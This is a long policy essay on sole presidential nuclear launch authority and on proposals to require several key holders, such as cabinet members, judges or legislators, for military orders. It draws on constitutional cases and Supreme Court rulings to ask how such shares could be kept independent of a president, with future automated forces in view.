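2. The president chooses an option. The Pentagon war room asks for a code from a card called the "biscuit", which takes a few seconds to check.
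3. The war room sends the crews a short message containing the war plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the weapons and another code that the crews compare with one in their safe. This takes a couple of minutes.
4. The crews launch. As many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order, and submarines could fire after about 15.

The biscuit, the card of codes that the president carries, shows that the caller is the president. Nobody has to check whether the president is sane or the order lawful. The war room's staff, rather than the president, hold the codes that unlock the weapons, but they have no authority to use them without an order. If a new rule required a second official's consent, these staff would have to enforce it, unless engineers also changed the codes. Under a command council, the machines themselves would check for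 the required signatures.

Military leaders can advise the president but must then transmit the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021 that, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Blair says the defense secretary does not have to confirm a launch, though many people believe otherwise. The 1986 law that places the secretary between the president and the commanders allows the president to direct otherwise.

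Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal. Strategic Command would also have little time to intervene, because the war room normally sends the order straight to the crews.

Sole authority rests on federal law as well as the Constitution. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites a law that lets the president have nuclear weapons delivered to the military for any use the president thinks national defense requires. Congress could amend that law, but a president might still claim the same power as commander in chief.

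### The case for one commander

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single executive in Federalist 70 (1788). He argued that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than several can. He opposed both an executive of two equals, like Rome's consuls, and a single executive who needed a council's consent. He warned that members of a council could blame one another for a bad decision, and the public would not know whom to punish. In Federalist 74, he wrote that directing a war requires one person in charge more than any other task of government does.

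Hamilton also thought a small council could be more dangerous than one ruler. An artful leader could unite its members, whose combined influence would make them harder to resist, and the public would watch one person more closely than a group. A command council drawn from one party would have this weakness, and its members' signatures could make a president's wrongful order look respectable.

Hamilton's worry about blame is easier to answer. If machines check individual signatures, investigators can see who approved an order, though not who persuaded whom to approve it. Hamilton was also defending a constitution that lets Congress declare war, and he thought slow deliberation was often useful in a legislature. His argument for a single commander therefore applies more strongly to running a war than to starting one.

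Whitlark argues in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* that one person can act faster than the 535 members of Congress and is less likely to leak the plan. If an enemy thought Congress might not approve a launch in time, it might doubt that the United States would fight, and might try to take advantage. Allies that rely on American protection might then consider building their own nuclear weapons.

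Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian, which even Blair, who wanted major changes, counted among the system's virtues. But in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) argue that a second check could strengthen civilian control. Currently, officers who receive an apparently irrational order must either carry it out or disobey without clear legal backing. If the law required other civilians to certify the order, officers could obey it when certified and lawfully refuse it otherwise. Automated forces would not disobey, so this benefit would mostly disappear, but the danger of a president acting without deliberation would remain.

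### Who would have to agree?

Betts and Waxman would have the defense secretary certify that an order to use nuclear weapons really came from the president, and the attorney general certify that it was legal. Either official could name someone else to do it. The rule would cover only first use, meaning a nuclear attack that does not answer an enemy's nuclear attack, and would not apply while the country was under attack.

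*How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) proposes that any use of nuclear weapons, including retaliation, require the president to get the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president would choose the attack, and the other two could only accept or refuse it, so the three would not have to negotiate a plan. Each of the two would have to judge whether the president was fit to give the order and whether the order was lawful.

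Gronlund and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Both have political legitimacy because the law already designates them to take over the president's nuclear authority if those above them die or leave office. Requiring the Speaker's agreement would involve Congress. And the president cannot dismiss either of them, whereas a president could fire a defense secretary or attorney general who refused, and keep firing replacements until one agreed.

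| Proposal | Who must agree | Which orders | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general | First use | Enemy attack |
| Gronlund and colleagues | Next two in the line of succession | Any use | One person or nobody, if others are unreachable |
| Markey-Lieu bill | Congress, in a declaration of war | First use | None |
| Peters bill | Defense secretary | First use | Declared war, nuclear attack or a detected missile launch |
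| Stone | A committee of congressional leaders | First use | None |

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would involve the whole of Congress by forbidding federal spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. The 2017 version let the president determine whether an enemy had already used nuclear weapons, so a president could have lifted the restriction alone. The 2025 version requires the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. But it does not say that the president may attack only the country that struck, so the text, read literally, would let the president respond to one enemy's strike by using nuclear weapons against another.

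Congress Docket (2025), a website that tracks legislation, lists no action on the House or Senate bill after referral to committee in January 2025. Neither had advanced by June 2026, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Markey also drafted an amendment to the 2026 defense bill with a similar restriction.

Representative Scott Peters proposed a narrower rule in *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*. The defense secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders from both parties, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders could not block the strike, but they might learn of the plan in time to object publicly. A 2022 bill by Representative Elissa Slotkin would have required the defense secretary only to notify Congress.

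In the 1980s, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists proposed a nuclear planning committee of congressional leaders, whose approval the president would need to use nuclear weapons first. A committee could meet faster than Congress and keep a secret better. It would also resemble a command council more than the other proposals do, because a majority could approve an order over the objections of a few members. But the committee would exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress as a whole, and the Constitution may bar legislators from taking part in executive decisions at all.

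Requiring a majority can block far fewer needed orders than giving each holder a veto. Suppose the president wants an order and the other holders each independently judge it correctly 90% of the time, as in the earlier examples. If the vice president and the Speaker must both agree, 1% of wrongful orders pass and 19% of needed ones fail. On the council of seven with a threshold of 4, 1.6% of wrongful orders pass but only about 0.1% of needed ones fail, because the council can still act if some holders mistakenly refuse.

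Protection from dismissal does not make an officeholder independent of the president. Vice presidents, for example, normally owe their place on the ticket to the president. If the vice president always agreed with the president, the proportion of wrongful orders that passed would rise from 1% to 10%. If the Speaker also always agreed, all wrongful orders would pass.

In law, Pakistan's system is closer to a council than the US system is. A 2010 act gives control of the country's nuclear weapons to a National Command Authority, which is chaired by the prime minister and includes senior ministers and military chiefs. It can decide by vote. But the army has ruled Pakistan directly for more than three decades of its history, so the number of civilian votes may be a poor guide to who would prevail.

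### Can the other officials answer in time?

Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near its coast in about half that time. Detection and transmission take up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair puts it at six minutes or less, after a briefing that may last only 30 seconds.

Gronlund and colleagues answer that the Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession so that the war room can find the successor if the president is killed. They argue that if the government trusts this system to transfer launch authority in a crisis, it should also trust the system to find two people to confirm an order.

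But Blair reports that when missile launches by North Korea and other countries triggered emergency conferences, key advisers were often not notified in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left only the president and the head of Strategic Command. This is a serious warning for a command council, though Blair gives no failure rate. The missing advisers had no power to approve or block an order, and a government would presumably try harder to reach officials whose signatures it needed. Still, these failures happened in an organization that had practiced for exactly this kind of emergency.

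Gronlund and colleagues would allow a launch with fewer approvals after a massive surprise attack, or when the president had to decide whether to launch missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. The war room would try to reach the president and two other people. If it could reach only one of the two, the president and that person could authorize a launch. If it could reach neither, the president could act alone.

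This is another falling threshold, with a further weakness. If the Speaker cannot be reached, the next person in line is the president pro tempore of the Senate, followed by the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense, whom the president can dismiss. A president with a loyal vice president would therefore need to cut off only two congressional leaders to get a panel of allies. Three people would still have to approve, but none would be independent of the president. Staff in the war room, where the senior person on duty is normally a colonel, would also decide who counted as unreachable.

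These risks may be acceptable for nuclear weapons because the exceptions apply only to an extreme attack, and satellites and radar would provide some evidence of one. A plotter could much more easily invent a small drone attack to justify an emergency exception for automated forces.

Betts and Waxman exempt retaliation, which avoids most of the problem of delay. It also answers much of Whitlark's objection about deterrence, since an enemy planning a nuclear attack would still face a president who could respond alone. Gronlund and colleagues add that most US nuclear weapons are on submarines, which would survive a first strike and could wait for an order. These replies are weaker when the United States threatens to use nuclear weapons first to defend an ally from a conventional invasion, because an enemy might reasonably hope that Congress or an attorney general would refuse to approve a launch.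 Whitlark thinks even two extra officials would cause harmful delay, and would prefer to train presidents better and have officials discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime.

Blair had a different concern about the Markey-Lieu bill. After Congress authorized nuclear use, the crisis could change and the president could still make a terrible decision. A command council would run the same risk whenever it signed a broad order.

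He also doubted that legal certification would mean much without firm guidelines written in advance. Military lawyers had already approved target plans that, by his estimate, included many hundreds of sites in cities. An attorney general with a few minutes to decide would probably defer to those lawyers. A judge on a command council would likewise need a clear legal standard set before the emergency, and enough information to apply it.

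### Could Congress impose such a rule?

Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, found no court decision that settled whether Congress can limit that power. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is weakest when a president acts against the will of Congress. The president then wins only if the Constitution puts the power beyond Congress's control. Mulligan also found no case in which a court had struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations.

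Opponents of limits argue that choosing a weapon during a war is a battlefield decision, like moving a unit from one hill to another, and that Congress cannot make it for the president. Their case is strongest when the country is defending itself, and the Markey-Lieu bill would apply even after a devastating non-nuclear attack. Requiring cabinet members to take part could also undermine the president's position as head of the military.

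Supporters reply that the Constitution lets Congress raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both. If Congress can refuse to create a weapon, they argue, it can also limit how the president uses it. Both 2025 bills rely on Congress's control of spending, whereas the 2017 Markey-Lieu bill would have directly prohibited the president from using the armed forces for a first strike. Spending limits give Congress a stronger legal basis, but Congress cannot use them to take away a power that belongs only to the president.

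This argument seems stronger for automated forces that do not exist yet. Congress could fund only machines that require several keys, and so decide what kind of force to create instead of restricting one the president already commands. That would not necessarily let Congress choose anyone it liked as a keyholder.

### Rare decisions and constant orders

The proposals depend on nuclear weapons being used rarely. No country has used one in war since 1945, whereas automated forces would act constantly. First use is also much easier to distinguish from retaliation with nuclear weapons. Automated forces might face drones, cyberattacks and border skirmishes every week, so an exception for "enemy attack" could apply almost all the time.

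Most of the nuclear proposals are meant to stop a president who is unstable, reckless or mistaken, while command keys for automated forces would have to stop one who is planning a coup. Such a president may be rational, so asking whether the president is mentally fit would not help. Asking whether the order is lawful would help only if the key holders could tell that its stated purpose was false.

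But a council would often have more than six minutes. Moving several battalions into a capital can usually wait for an hour of discussion, although there is no time to get even one signature before shooting down an incoming missile. A command rule could let machines intercept missiles under a standing order but require new approval before they entered a city or crossed a border. Those events are easier to define than an "emergency", though the machines would still need a reliable way to detect their location.

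## Can an official whom the president can dismiss hold an independent share?

If the defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs refuses to sign an order, the president can dismiss that person and ask a successor. A holder's independence therefore depends on who can dismiss the holder, and even more on who chooses the replacement. If the number of signatures required stays the same when a seat is empty, a dismissal helps the president only once a more willing successor can sign.

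### One evening in October 1973

On October 20, 1973, President Richard Nixon wanted to get rid of Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal and had subpoenaed recordings of Nixon's conversations. Under the rules, only the attorney general could dismiss Cox. The events of that evening became known as the Saturday Night Massacre:

1. Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate not to do so except for extraordinary improprieties, so he refused and resigned.
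2. The order passed to his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, who had given similar assurances. He also refused and left office.
3. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, became acting attorney general. He had made no such promise and thought the president was entitled to give the order. He dismissed Cox.

Richardson and Ruckelshaus had urged Bork not to resign as well, because they feared leaving the department without leaders. The third official in such a sequence may therefore comply for respectable reasons. The two officials who had made a promise kept it. Three people are too few to prove much, but asking every future key holder for a public promise would take almost no effort.

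Nixon's success did not last. Public anger forced him to hand over some recordings and accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. But this took months and depended on courts and a Congress that a successful coup might have shut down.

### Asking until somebody agrees

Suppose each person who occupies a post would comply with an order with probability q, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one of m people complies is:

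1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If q, the chance that an official complies, is 0.3, any one official will probably refuse. But the chance that at least one of three complies is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and with ten officials it is 97%.

Real successors' decisions would not be independent of one another. A president would look for people who seemed willing, which would make compliance more likely. But each refusal would warn the next official that something is wrong, and a string of resignations would alert the public.

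The same calculation applies to the council of seven. The table covers only orders that the president wants. As before, each of the other holders approves a wrongful order with probability 0.1 and a needed one with probability 0.9.

| Secretary and chairman | Wrongful orders passed, threshold 4 | Wrongful orders passed, threshold 5 | Needed orders passed, threshold 4 | Needed orders passed, threshold 5 |
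|---|---|---|---|---|
| President cannot replace them | 1.6% | 0.13% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| President can try three people in each post | 4.8% | 0.54% | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| President can keep replacing them | 34% | 5.2% | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| President dismisses both and the seats stay empty | 0.37% | 0.01% | 94.8% | 65.6% |

If the president can keep replacing the secretary and the chairman, the same wrongful orders pass as when both always side with the president. Unlimited replacement therefore lets the president absorb their shares, even if the first people in both posts were entirely independent.

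Presidents have this power because a secretary can be wrong. In the figures, an honest president who can replace a mistaken secretary gets slightly more needed orders approved. The gain is small because the council can already outvote one or two mistaken holders.

### Two rulings on one day

For about ninety years, Congress could make some officials harder to dismiss. In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law let presidents dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt cited none of these. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly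 judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot do all the work alone, and that voters can hold the president responsible for what subordinates do only if the president can dismiss those subordinates. The majority also relied on laws passed by the first Congress in 1789, which assumed that presidents could remove department heads. Because the FTC writes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies, the majority concluded that it exercises executive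 power and that its members' protection from removal is unconstitutional.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution mentions no such power of dismissal and leaves it to Congress to create offices. On her reading, the debate of 1789 was about whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, and did not settle whether Congress could limit a president's reasons for dismissing an official. She also quoted the warning in the 1935 decision that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

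Her most useful point for a command council is that a president can get around a legal limit on the number of commissioners from one party by dismissing everyone from the other. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled, both Republicans. A council with a falling threshold would have the same weakness.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court voted five to four to leave Cook in her post while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause, reasoning that the Federal Reserve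 follows a distinct historical tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not control.

Roberts explained that a weak standard of cause would not be enough, because a governor who knew that any alleged misstep could justify dismissal would feel that pressure in every vote. A key holder would feel it too, and might sign to avoid an investigation even if the president never made an open threat. Cook's protection is also limited, since Trump may try again after giving her a hearing, and the Court did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would be sufficient cause.

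Both cases were also slow. Cook waited ten months for the ruling that kept her in office. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the Court should have settled her case with a brief order the previous fall (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Slaughter waited 15 months, and the Court let her dismissal take effect in the meantime. If a dismissed key holder loses the share at once, winning in court a year later would help little.

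### Could Congress protect a key commissioner?

The ruling against Slaughter probably reaches well beyond the FTC. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling almost certainly invalidates similar removal protections at other agencies, such as the one that regulates energy. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad".

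Suppose Congress gave the defense secretary's share to a key commissioner, whom the president would appoint for seven years and could dismiss only for misconduct. The commissioner would not regulate or sue anybody. The majority also accepted that some offices carry no executive power, such as those that only investigate and report to Congress, but an official who could only report would have no share. The commissioner would be useful because they could withhold approval from a military order, and that power is much closer to the president's role as commander in chief than anything the FTC does.

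The commissioner could not draw support from history as the Federal Reserve's governors could. Roberts described early state governors who could act only with a council's consent, and said the Framers had deliberately rejected that model. He added that George Washington had complained during the Revolutionary War about the delays that Congress's committees caused. A lawyer defending a command council would have to explain how it differed from the model the Framers rejected.

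Even the dissenters might not vote to protect a commissioner who holds a key. Sotomayor wrote that the 1935 precedent would not have stopped the Court from intervening if Congress kept a president from carrying out constitutional functions in areas like war. The best reply is that one commissioner among seven keyholders could not block the president, because four others could still approve the order. That reply fails if the rule requires the commissioner's signature.

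The Court left two other possibilities open. One concerns inferior officers, who work under a superior whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that earlier cases let Congress protect some inferior officers from dismissal if they have limited duties and no role in making policy. Approving or refusing an order may count as a limited duty, but deciding whether the army should act is hard to separate from policy. If the commissioner's superior could overrule a refusal, the superior would control the signature.

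The other concerns courts whose judges lack life tenure, such as the Tax Court. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces is a similar body. Its civilian judges serve 15-year terms and already handle military law, and they may keep their removal protection. But they decide appeals after a court-martial, and the Supreme Court might treat approving an operation in advance as an executive act, no matter who does it.

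Removal protection that a court later strikes down could be worse than none. In earlier cases, the Court struck down the removal protection and left the rest of the law in place. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide whether to do the same for the FTC. If the Court struck down only a key commissioner's protection, the machines would still accept the commissioner's signature, but the president could replace any commissioner who refused to sign. Congress could reduce this risk by making the share lapse if a court strikes down the protection.

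### A general's post and a general's commission

By law, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs serves a four-year term at the pleasure of the president, who can also relieve any commander. In 1951, President Harry Truman relieved General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his Korean War policy. If Truman had lacked that power, a general would have been setting national policy.

In February 2025, Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Brown, less than halfway through his term. The same evening, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the removal of the head of the Navy and the Air Force's second most senior officer, and said he was replacing the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He later explained that he did not want the lawyers to be roadblocks to a president's orders. Others dismissed later that year included the general who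 led the National Security Agency and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth forced out the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George. The acting replacement, General Christopher LaNeve, had been Hegseth's military aide.

This shows how quickly a president can replace the people in posts that might carry a share. It doesn't show that the president was preparing to give wrongful orders, and a new administration may want different commanders for ordinary reasons. Brown's successor, Dan Caine, had retired from the military and had never held any of the senior posts that the law normally requires of a chairman. Trump waived that requirement, as the law allows.

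An officer can lose a post without losing their commission, which is their legal status as an officer. Brown lost his post but remained a general until he retired. In peacetime, a president normally needs a court-martial or a formal board to expel an officer from the military. In wartime, the president can dismiss an officer outright, though the officer may demand a trial.

Congress could therefore attach a share to an officer's commission. If the chairman received a share for four years and kept it after being relieved, the president could not transfer it by choosing a new chairman. The Supreme Court upheld a similar limit in *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which concerned a naval cadet engineer whom the Navy had discharged in peacetime without a court-martial. But that case protected an officer's place in the service and gave him no say over operations. Sotomayor warned that the majority's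 reasoning might now threaten even that protection.

A relieved officer who still had a share would also cause practical problems. The president could send the officer somewhere remote, and the officer would no longer receive the chairman's briefings. The law would have to bar superiors from ordering an officer to sign. Whether officers should hold shares at all is a separate question, but a share attached to the chairman's post does little to constrain the president.

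### Making a dismissal useless

One remedy is to choose holders whom the president did not appoint and cannot dismiss, such as the Speaker, a governor or a judge with life tenure. The president might still be able to remove them from the council. The Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt from 1790, included the vice president and the chief justice. The majority in *Slaughter* said that a president could have removed either from the commission, though not from their main office. Sotomayor answered that there was no evidence that this ever happened, and that a president could not have appointed another chief justice to fill the vacancy. On a command council, a vacancy would not help a plotter as long as the threshold was fixed and the president could not name a stand-in.

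The drawback is that others decide how long such a seat stays empty. In October 2023, the House went 22 days without an elected Speaker. One such absence does little harm if the threshold is 4 shares, but noticeably more if it is 5.

Quorum rules could prevent an agency from acting while a seat is vacant. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or require a supermajority, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other party. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work, but warns that these requirements might cause agencies to act slowly or not at all.

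A quorum is much less useful for a command council that always needs four signatures than for a commission that can act by a majority of its remaining members. If six of seven holders must take part and each is available 90% of the time, the council cannot act 15% of the time, compared with 0.3% if it needs only four. Any two holders could also block an order by staying away, so a threshold of four would work much like a threshold of six. Democrats in the Texas House used this tactic in August 2025, when they left the state for two weeks to delay a vote on redistricting.

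A supermajority rule should require a fixed number of signatures, just as the Federal Election Commission requires a fixed number of votes. If the rule instead required a fraction of the holders present, the number of signatures needed would fall when fewer holders were present.

Congress could also delay the effect of a dismissal. If a dismissed secretary kept the share for 30 days, a president could ask only one secretary during that time. In the example with a probability of 0.3, the chance of getting the signature would fall from 66% to 30%. Because the seat would never be empty, the delay would cause little paralysis unless the dismissed secretary were ill, unreachable or determined to block everything. But it would let a dismissed official use a share of command against the president's wishes, which is very close to what the Court has just forbidden.

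A safer version would cancel the old share immediately and make the successor wait 30 days for a new one. The president could then dismiss anybody at any time but would not quickly gain a signature by doing so. However, every dismissal, including a justified one, would leave a share vacant for a month. If the president dismissed both the secretary and the chairman during an invasion, 94.8% of the orders that were needed and that the president wanted would still pass with a threshold of 4, but only 65.6% would pass with a threshold of 5.

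The last remedy is to give shares only to successors whom the Senate has confirmed for that particular post. A rule that accepted confirmation for any post would have allowed Bork, whom the Senate had confirmed as solicitor general, to use his predecessor's share. It would also have allowed Christopher Miller, whom the Senate had confirmed to run the National Counterterrorism Center, to do so when Trump dismissed Defense Secretary Mark Esper in November 2020 and named Miller acting secretary the same day. The stricter rule would have excluded both men.

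This rule is probably easier to defend in court than a limit on dismissal, since the Constitution already gives the Senate a part in appointing senior officials. How much it slows the president down depends on how fast the Senate acts. The Senate confirmed Caine seven weeks after Brown's dismissal. The delay might be slight when the president's party controls the Senate, but an opposition majority might take much longer than seven weeks or refuse altogether.

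Waiting periods and confirmation rules work best against a president who dismisses an official for refusing a particular order, but they do little against one who replaces the secretary and the chairman early, gets loyal successors confirmed, and submits the wrongful order a year later. A country that gives shares to both posts should therefore set its threshold assuming that both officials will sign whatever the president signs.

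## Should legislators and opposition leaders hold shares?

A president cannot dismiss a member of Congress, so giving a share to a legislator avoids the main weakness of giving one to a defense secretary or a general. A country could require a vote of the whole legislature, or it could give a share to the leader of the majority or of the opposition.

A whole legislature can hold a share. Shamir's method could divide that share among the 435 members of the House of Representatives so that any 218 of them could sign with it. Neither the Speaker nor a clerk could then falsely claim a majority. But hundreds of people would have to see the order, and legislatures are slow. Congress took one day to declare war on Japan after the attack on Pearl Harbor and three days to authorize force after September 11, 2001, and it usually takes much longer. A full vote suits decisions that can wait, such as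 whether to put a new kind of automated force into service.

A single leader can answer in minutes. Under unified government, though, the majority's leader belongs to the president's party, and the recent war-powers votes suggest that they would usually sign. The opposition's leader belongs to a different party from the president's, whoever wins the election.

Suppose an order needs five of seven signatures, and the president, defense secretary, chairman and Speaker always sign together. The judge and the governor still approve 10% of wrongful orders and 90% of needed ones. The opposition leader is warier, approving 2% and 70%. For orders the president wants, the results are:

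| Who holds the Senate seat | Wrongful orders passed | Needed orders passed |
|---|---|---|
| A loyal member of the president's party | 100% | 100% |
| The opposition leader, whose signature is optional | 21% | 99.7% |
| The opposition leader, whose signature is mandatory | 2% | 70% |

Giving the opposition leader a share is valuable mostly because it keeps a fifth signature away from the president's bloc. An opposition leader who wrongly refuses three in ten needed orders does little harm if the judge or the governor can sign instead, but great harm if nobody else can.

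### The opposition's motives

An opposition leader has personal reasons to refuse to support a power grab. It could prevent the next election, which the leader hopes to win, and the leader would be one of its most likely victims. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the opposition-controlled National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end it less than three hours later. A senior intelligence official testified that the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, was on a list of people to arrest.

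But opposition leaders also gain when a president fails, which gives them a reason to refuse needed orders. In January 1991, the US Senate authorized war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by 52 votes to 47. Only ten Democrats voted yes, and their leader, George Mitchell, voted no. The Democrats who voted no may have sincerely wanted to give economic sanctions more time, so the vote does not prove a partisan motive.

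A German vote in November 2001 is a clearer example. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied a deployment for the war in Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government. The Christian Democrats supported the deployment but not Schröder, so they voted against the motion. It passed 336 to 326.

Legislators could also withhold their shares to bargain over other policies. In 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator, delayed more than 400 military promotions for up to ten months over the Pentagon's policy of paying for travel to get abortions. His party controlled neither the presidency nor the Senate. He failed to change the policy, but a legislator whose signature was required on military orders would have had far more leverage.

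Opposition parties seem most willing to cooperate when an enemy attacks their own country. Only one member of Congress voted against authorizing force after the September 11 attacks in 2001. The risk that opposition leaders will withhold their shares is therefore greater in disputed operations abroad. A day's delay often does less harm there, though it could be disastrous for an ally under invasion.

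### Three rulings against Congress

In the United States, a share for any member of Congress would probably be unconstitutional. A federal law once let either house of Congress overturn the attorney general's decision not to deport someone. The House used this power to overturn six such decisions at once, without debate or a recorded vote, and before members had received the text. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the House had in effect made law, which requires the approval of both houses and presentation to the president for signature or veto.

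In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an officer it can remove, because Congress would then control how the government executes the law. The case concerned a budget law that gave the comptroller general, who heads Congress's auditing agency, the final say over which spending the president had to cut. The president appoints the comptroller general, but only Congress can remove one. The Court also noted that no officer of the United States may serve in Congress, so a Speaker could not hold a share if it counted as an office.

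The closest precedent to a command council is a review board for two Washington airports. In 1986, Congress agreed to transfer National and Dulles airports to a regional authority, on condition that nine members of Congress sit on a board that could veto the authority's budget, bonds, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive. By law, they served "in their individual capacities", as representatives of airport users. People living under the flight paths sued, and in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. The Court held that agents of Congress could not hold the veto if it was executive power, and that Congress had to pass a law to exercise it if it was legislative power. The board had not vetoed the disputed master plan, and the Court accepted that the arrangement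 might prove harmless, but saw it as a blueprint for expanding Congress's power.

The same reasoning would apply to a Speaker or opposition leader who signs military orders. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that two congressional officials could not sit on the Federal Election Commission even as nonvoting members. That ruling would weaken any defense of a council on the grounds that one holder among seven has no veto.

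The airports law also provided that if judges struck down the review board, the authority's directors could no longer take the actions that had been subject to its veto. A similar clause in a command law would keep a court ruling from leaving the president with a council that had no legislators on it. But it would also leave the machines without a valid command rule until Congress passed a new one, perhaps during a war.

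### Conditions that Congress could impose

Congress cannot get around these rulings by making its members' seats a condition of funding. The airports authority's lawyers argued that Congress could set terms when it gave up federal property, but the Court disagreed. Congress could still refuse to pay for automated forces, or forbid their use for certain purposes until it passes a law allowing that use.

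Deeks and Waxman (2023), in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, discuss a bill to keep machines from making nuclear launch decisions. They think a ban on spending money to develop such machines would probably be easier to defend legally than a ban on using them, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to create military forces. They found only one law restricting a president's use of a weapon already in the arsenal, a restriction on anti-personnel mines that Congress repealed before it changed what the military did.

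A law that chooses who must sign is harder to defend. In 1996, Justice Department lawyers wrote that the president alone may select the people who exercise operational command. Congress has barred transfers of detainees from Guantanamo unless the defense secretary certifies them, which resembles requiring a second signature, but the secretary works for the president, unlike a legislator or opposition leader.

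A law's default matters a great deal after *Chadha*. If the president may act until Congress objects, opponents must pass a law to stop the operation, and need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Either house can stop the operation by doing nothing if the law requires Congress to approve it first.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, uses the second default. In this proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, Congress would designate "Protected Use Cases" in which the executive branch could not use certain kinds of AI without specific approval. Candidates include domestic military deployments, domestic intelligence, criminal investigations and prosecutions. The process would work as follows:

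1. Congress funds development and testing, which need no further approval.
2. The president submits a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what.
3. The two branches negotiate changes.
4. Congress approves that system by passing an ordinary law, which can include an expiry date, reporting duties and limits on later modifications.

Officials who willfully used an unapproved system, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress could approve some low-risk classes of systems in advance, such as narrow AI.

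O'Keefe compares legislative review of an AI system to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head. A general law cannot define good character in a machine, but legislators could examine a particular system much as they examine a nominee.

Because Congress would act by passing a law, the proposal avoids the problem in *Chadha*. But Congress would approve only the system, which might then carry out thousands of orders no legislator had seen. A president whose party controlled both houses might win approval for machines that obeyed the president alone, although the filibuster would usually give the Senate minority some say. Criminal penalties would also deter a plotter less than an ordinary official, since a successful plotter might control the prosecutors. Congress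 could reduce these risks by approving only systems with divided keys.

O'Keefe concedes that a polarized Congress may handle technical decisions badly, and proposes a congressional office for AI research with separate majority and minority staffs. The office would help even an opposition leader who held no share, by providing experts who do not work for the president.

### Prior approval in Germany

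Germany's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), or Parliamentary Participation Act, requires the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before the government sends soldiers into armed operations abroad. The Bundestag can approve or reject the government's request but cannot rewrite it, according to the legal study *Das Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, and the government decides the operational details. A key holder could likewise approve or reject an order but not change it.

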